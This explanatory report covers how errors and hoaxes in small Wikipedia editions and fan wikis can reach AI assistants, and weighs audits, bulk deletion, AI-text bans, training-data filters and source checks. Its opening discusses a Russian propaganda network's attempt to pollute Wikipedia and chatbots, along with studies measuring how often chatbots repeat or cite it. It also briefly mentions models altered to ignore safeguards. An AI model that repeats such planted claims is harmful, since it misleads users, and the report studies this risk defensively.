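The same researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about material from the network. None warned them about it, and Gemini repeated an unverified claim that EU leaders had rejected a plan for military aid to Ukraine. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* concludes that the network succeeded in polluting both Wikipedia and AI models. But the chatbots could have found the material on the network's own sites, so the test doesn't show that Wikipedia played any part.

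Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported a rate of 33%. A month later Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 English prompts, repeating each prompt from Britain and Switzerland. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports that 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The paper criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to dispute it.

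The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 came from five of NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from five that the researchers wrote about very specific stories. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. About 11% of the answers to the ten narrow prompts cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They argue that on such a subject a chatbot uses whatever it can find, even if nobody has tried to manipulate it. Many subjects in a small language are probably data voids, which is why the illustrative small-language question is so likely to retrieve the false page. But the researchers used only 13 different prompts, all in English, so their 5% figure can't be applied to Tatar or Bashkir.

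Maristany de las Casas tested more languages, putting 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source that he attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The wording of the question mattered more than its language. Answers cited such sources 11% of the time when the question was neutral and 24% of the time when it demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. They did so in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. All five languages have plenty of reliable reporting on the war, so the results are weak evidence about languages that don't.

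### The missing link to a live answer

None of these experiments, audits and demonstrations traces a false claim from a small Wikipedia edition to a live assistant's answer. In the closest complete case, Encanto 2, the AI Overview cited the Idea Wiki article and repeated its details, but Idea Wiki is an English-language fan wiki. DFRLab found links on Wikipedia and claims in chatbot answers but did not connect the two. The Seediq demonstration did not involve a false page or establish a cause.

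Few people could notice such a case, because they would have to read the small language, know that the claim was false and recognise the page it came from, which the assistant might not cite. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

A false answer that matches a page is not enough to show that the assistant got the claim there, since the model could have learned it in training or found it on another site. To test this, researchers could start with an error that an edition's editors had already found and were about to correct. They would ask the same question many times before and after the correction and record the sources each time. The repetition is needed because assistants can answer identical prompts differently. If the false answer cited the page and disappeared once the assistant fetched the corrected version, retrieval would be the likely cause.

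## What reduces the risk, and what it costs

Volunteers can delete a false page from a wiki, developers can filter it out of the text they collect, and an assistant can check it before repeating it. Deletion protects all later readers, but someone has to recognise that the page is false, and thinly staffed editions lack people who can. Filters and automatic checks don't depend on the edition's editors, but few of them test whether a sentence is true.

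### Auditing a small wiki

Outsiders can examine a whole wiki at once, in what Meta-Wiki calls a small wiki audit. In September 2020, a month after the Scots articles made the news, *More large-scale errors at a "small" wiki* (Bri, Eddie891 and Smallbones, 2020) summarised an audit of the Malagasy Wiktionary, a dictionary that explains words from many languages in Malagasy. A volunteer called Metaknowledge wrote the audit with help from four other editors and an anonymous fluent Malagasy speaker.

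The auditors found that three bots had created more than 99% of the dictionary's six million or so pages. The main bot's owner was the only active administrator and had made six edits by hand in 90 days. Of 100 randomly sampled entries for non-Malagasy words, the auditors rated 22 correct and usable, 29 partly usable and 49 unusable. The bot's owner had estimated that translation errors were below 5%, though he admitted that he had "no precise idea".

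The audit strongly recommended deleting every entry for a non-Malagasy word and telling the bots' owners to stop creating entries automatically. It also recommended, less strongly, deleting the 41,902 entries that had no definition.

A random sample of 100 articles is enough to reveal a widespread problem. On the Scots edition, about 35 of the 100 would have been the teenager's, and a Scots speaker would have recognised the problem within a few pages. But Chinese Wikipedia has over a million articles, so the same sample would have had at most a 2% chance of including any of Zhemao's 206, and the auditor would still have had to realise that the article was invented. On the Croatian edition, an auditor could have found the distortion by choosing articles on the Second World War, but the administrators could have ignored the auditor's recommendations.

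### Deleting in bulk and closing an edition

An audit takes a few people days or weeks, but fixing the errors by hand can be impossible. The Malagasy auditors thought that even a community as large as the English Wiktionary's could not manually clean up after the bots, so they recommended bulk deletion.

Bulk deletion also removes good pages. The Malagasy dictionary had about 4.95 million entries for non-Malagasy words. If the sample was representative, deleting them all would remove about 2.4 million unusable entries and 1.1 million correct ones. The deletion would not affect other wikis that the same bots had edited, such as the Cherokee Wiktionary (about 218,000 edits) and the Kurdish one (about 127,000).

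Bulk deletion works best when one person or program wrote most of the bad pages, because the software can list every page an account created. This was true of the Scots articles and most of Zhemao's. Bulk deletion helps little when false details are scattered through other people's articles, or when the administrators who would do it want to keep the text.

Closing an edition is a stronger measure. The Language Committee can accept a proposal to close one and have its content moved to the Incubator, as it did with Greenlandic. The 2014 proposal to close Scots Wikipedia shows what might be lost. If it had succeeded, the teenager could not have written most of his articles, but there would also have been no scandal in 2020 and no edition for the 100 or more volunteers to repair. According to Wikipedia's article on the Scots edition, the director of the Scots Language Centre saw "potential to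 be a great online focus" for the language in the existing site.

Closing an edition does not remove copies of it elsewhere. According to a November 2025 task on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), two months after the Greenlandic edition closed, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's data service for large users, should not be producing snapshots of closed projects. Staff started on the task, then marked it as blocked or paused. New trial editions could also fill up with machine translation. The Foundation's translation service, MinT, covers 27 languages that had no Wikipedia when the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* was published.

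### Rules on AI-written text

The German and English editions banned most AI-written text in early 2026. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes the German rule. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes the exceptions to the English rule, and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* covers the guidance for reviewers.

| | German edition | English edition |
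|---|---|---|
| Vote | 208 to 108, February 2026 | 40 to 2, March 2026 |
| What the rule bans | Text that a language model wrote or edited, in articles and on discussion pages | Using a language model to write or rewrite article content |
| AI corrections | Spelling and grammar only | Basic copyedits to an editor's own writing, after human review |
| AI translation | Allowed if the editor fully checks it | Allowed if the editor knows the source language well enough to check it |
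| Evidence against an editor | Must be very clear before a block | Writing style alone is not enough |

The previous English guideline banned only using AI to write new articles from scratch, and many editors saw it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The English edition also has a "speedy deletion" rule that lets an administrator delete a clearly AI-generated article without a long discussion.

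Some German voters objected that nobody could enforce a ban without a reliable way to detect AI text. Others thought such a broad rule should need a two-thirds majority, which the vote missed, at 65.8%.

The best available figures on English Wikipedia come from the detection company Pangram. Lebleu, who helped found the edition's AI clean-up project, said in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* that Pangram's software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts as AI-generated in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Lebleu thought the fall might be due to the rules or to models whose text is harder to detect. Editors did not adopt the ban until 20 March, which weakens the first explanation.

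AI text can be accurate. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* argues that using AI is not necessarily a problem if the content is correct. The organisation, which trains people to edit, ran the AI detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles from its programmes, and it flagged 178 (5.8%). A ban spares reviewers from checking each AI-written article for errors but also excludes some good work.

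The bans would have prevented almost none of the earlier failures. The Scots teenager used a dictionary, and Zhemao and the Croatian administrators wrote their own falsehoods. The Greenlandic articles were translations, which both editions still allow if someone checks them, but almost nobody on the Greenlandic edition could check them. The bans mainly protect against programs that can write pages faster than people can read them.

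Any small edition can copy the wording, but few could enforce it. The Decoder reports that the English clean-up project has more than 200 registered volunteers, over twice the number of active editors on the Gujarati edition. According to the July 2026 talk on Diff, the Kannada edition has five administrators and the Hindi edition about seven. The speaker saw this enforcement gap, not the technology itself, as the main risk. A false accusation also does more harm on a small edition, because the accused may be one of its few regular editors.

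Assistants may do some of the enforcement. Lebleu said that Claude has sometimes refused to write a Wikipedia article because of Wikipedia's policies. Such refusals take no work from volunteers, but a determined user can switch to an openly available model altered to ignore such limits. It is unclear whether Claude would refuse a request for an edition without a ban.

### Filtering the text that models learn from

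Developers can leave poor pages out of their training data even if the wiki keeps them. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) tested this on every edition except English. The study appeared at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology.

The researchers used three filters that developers normally apply to text from the open web. The first deletes characters outside the language's usual script, such as Latin letters in Cherokee. The second removes articles whose text exactly matches another's. The third, MinHash, compares short pieces of text to estimate how much two articles overlap, and removes those that overlap by more than 85%.

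| Filter | Articles removed | Characters removed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong script | 0.01% | 3.33% | English text in the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming |
| Exact copies | 1% | 0.16% | One sentence shared by 48 articles on places in the Dagbani edition |
| Near-copies | 28.33% | 8.18% | Bot-written articles in the Cebuano edition |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% | |

The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". The Cebuano edition lost 80% to the near-copy filter alone. Editions with more bot-written articles tended to lose more.

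The researchers then trained two small language models for each of 50 languages, one on the edition's full text and one on the filtered text, and asked them to sort passages by topic. Most pairs scored within five percentage points of each other, so the removed text had contributed little. Filtering improved the Cebuano model's score by 12% but lowered the Acehnese model's by about as much. The Acehnese edition, in a language of Indonesia, had only about 13,000 articles, and the filters removed more than half. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of articles at random, and models trained on the remaining text did considerably worse on average.

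They also took XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained it further on languages it had not learned. Filtered text generally helped with the poorer editions, and this time Acehnese improved too. On a reading test, all but one of the models did better with filtered text. The benefit was less clear when they trained one model on 100 languages from scratch. On a test of logical inference, filtering slightly lowered scores in all but two languages.

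None of these filters checks facts. They would have kept the silver mine article, the distorted article on Jasenovac and most of the teenager's Scots articles, which used the right alphabet and weren't near-copies of anything else in the edition. They would also have removed most of Lsjbot's articles, whose facts are largely correct.

That makes the filters a poor choice for retrieval. For example, the edition in Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, has articles on Philippine regions that repeat the same sentences with different population figures. A model learns little about writing Pangasinan from the repetition, but an assistant needs a region's page to answer a question about its population.

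### Comparing editions

An assistant could instead check a claim when it needs it, much as Yifan did. If someone asked about the silver mine at Kashin and the assistant found the Chinese article, it would extract the main claims (a discovery in 1344, 40,000 workers, a series of wars with Moscow), translate the names, and search the Russian and English editions. It would find the town and the principality of Tver but not the mine.

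The assistant then has to decide what the mine's absence from the Russian edition means. Suppose that one in 100 claims of this sort is false, and that the Russian edition omits 99% of the false claims but only 1% of the true ones, since its editors would be very unlikely to miss a mine this large. The table works through 10,000 such claims and 10,000 claims about the founding dates of villages that other editions seldom cover. All the numbers are made up.

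| | Giant Russian mine | Founding date of a village |
|---|---|---|
| False claims missing from the other edition | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| True claims missing from the other edition | 99 of 9,900 | 9,405 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a missing claim is false | 50% | about 1% |

The mine's absence from the Russian edition raises the chance that the content is false from 1% to 50%, which is enough to justify a warning or a check of the footnotes. The village's absence barely changes that chance. Comparing editions therefore doesn't help with local subjects that only one edition covers, which are the subjects where an assistant most depends on a small edition.

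A translated article can be mistaken for independent confirmation of the original. Page histories can help, since they show which version is older and sometimes record that one is a translation of the other.

If two editions disagree, the assistant also needs a way to choose between them. It might use the edition whose editors are closest to the subject, which would work for Kashin, but for Jasenovac it would favour the Croatian article over the accurate German and English ones. Telling the user about the disagreement would be safer, though the models Sharma and colleagues tested seldom did so.

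Each comparison requires more searches and more text for the model to process. Text in some languages also takes more computation. According to Diff, the same content can take two to three times as many tokens in Hindi as in English.

### Checking sources and keeping labels

Comparing an assistant's answer with the page it cites would catch some errors, such as the Overview claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, but not the false account of the Kashin mine, because the Chinese article did describe such a mine. To catch that error, the assistant would have to check the article's footnotes, which cited the paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

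An English Wikipedia editor has built an AI tool that checks whether an article's sources support its text. Lebleu warned that the tool can be wrong, but called it a first step towards filtering out clear cases. Demand for it seems likely to grow, since Lebleu said that AI-written articles now rarely cite invented sources but very often cite real ones that don't support the text.

Even a perfect checker needs access to the source. It could not have read the Russian books that exist only on paper, and if it treated every unavailable book as suspicious, it would penalise articles on medieval Tver written in good faith. Small editions would probably be affected most, since much of the writing about their regions is not online. Many niche wikis cite no sources, so the checker would have nothing to compare their articles against.

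Fan fiction needs a much simpler remedy. When a search system splits a wiki into passages, it could label each one, for example "from Idea Wiki, a collection of invented works". A model that received the Encanto 2 passage with this label would have good reason not to give a release date. Someone would have to classify each wiki once, and the label would add a few words to each passage.

The label would be wrong for Idea Wiki's biography of Joseph Fiennes, and wikis that mix official and invented material would need labels for individual pages. It also wouldn't help with a hoax on a wiki meant to be accurate. Still, it would deal with most of the known fan-wiki errors with little effort.

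### Giving small editions less weight

A search system could also rank every page from a thinly staffed edition lower, or exclude such editions altogether. The argument is that errors there last longer and the assistant's user often can't read the page to judge it. This approach also doesn't depend on the edition's volunteers. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that Greenlandic is already under pressure in schools and government offices, and that nonsense written by outsiders could fill one of the few places where people see the language online. This concern supports keeping bad text out of training data and closing the edition as much as it supports a lower ranking.

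Lowering a page's score changes little when it is the only page on its subject. Suppose a system halves the score of a small edition's page from 0.8 to 0.4. For a question in English, several good pages scoring 0.7 would rank above it. For a question about a village that no one else has described, the next page might score 0.1, so the small edition's page would still come first. Only excluding the page would keep it out of the answer, and the assistant would then have no page about the village to use.

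Whether excluding an edition is better depends on how often its pages are wrong. If 5 of every 100 answers that rely on it are false, excluding it prevents 5 wrong answers and loses 95 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which could be true for the dose of a medicine but is unlikely for a village's founding date. If half the answers were wrong, excluding the edition would make sense for almost any subject.

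The number of editors also predicts that error rate poorly. Croatian Wikipedia was better staffed than its neighbours while its administrators protected false text. The Inari Saami edition has about as many articles per active user as the Gujarati edition, but a fluent speaker reads every Inari Saami article. Tatariya and colleagues' best quality group includes 113 editions in languages with very little digital text. Their ranking measures copied and misplaced text rather than accuracy, but it suggests that many small communities look after their pages.

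Excluding an edition from AI retrieval could also make the edition worse. It may be the only reference work in its language, and some of its readers become editors. The Wikimedia Foundation already complains that AI systems use Wikipedia's content while sending it fewer visitors. If exclusion reduced readership further, fewer competent readers would see the remaining errors, so the errors would last longer.

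The stronger case is for judging individual pages, which would not penalise the Inari Saami editors for the state of the Greenlandic edition. An assistant could use a page that has several editors and sources it can check, and add a warning when it uses one that a single account wrote and nobody has edited since. This is more work than ranking whole editions, and page histories can also mislead, as they did when Zhemao used sockpuppets.

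### What editors of small wikis ask for

The speaker on Diff, who builds tools for small and Indian-language wikis, wants developers to test AI tools on scripts such as Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil before communities adopt them, because a tool that does well in English may be slower, more expensive and less accurate in Gujarati. This was one of his two requests, neither of which was for better AI or for the wikis' pages to rank lower.

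He also wants editors to be able to find a maintained tool in under five minutes. Toolforge, Wikimedia's hosting service for volunteer-made software, has more than 4,000 tools, and most editors learn about them by word of mouth. His project, WhichTool, lets an editor describe a task in their own language and suggests tools that still work.

He has a stake in the second request, and one speaker can't represent hundreds of communities. Both requests would take little work compared with auditing or rewriting an edition, and they would save the existing editors time. But neither would bring in new editors, and he identified the shortage of people as the real gap. The Scots volunteers asked for people directly, and their edition was still short of editors afterwards.
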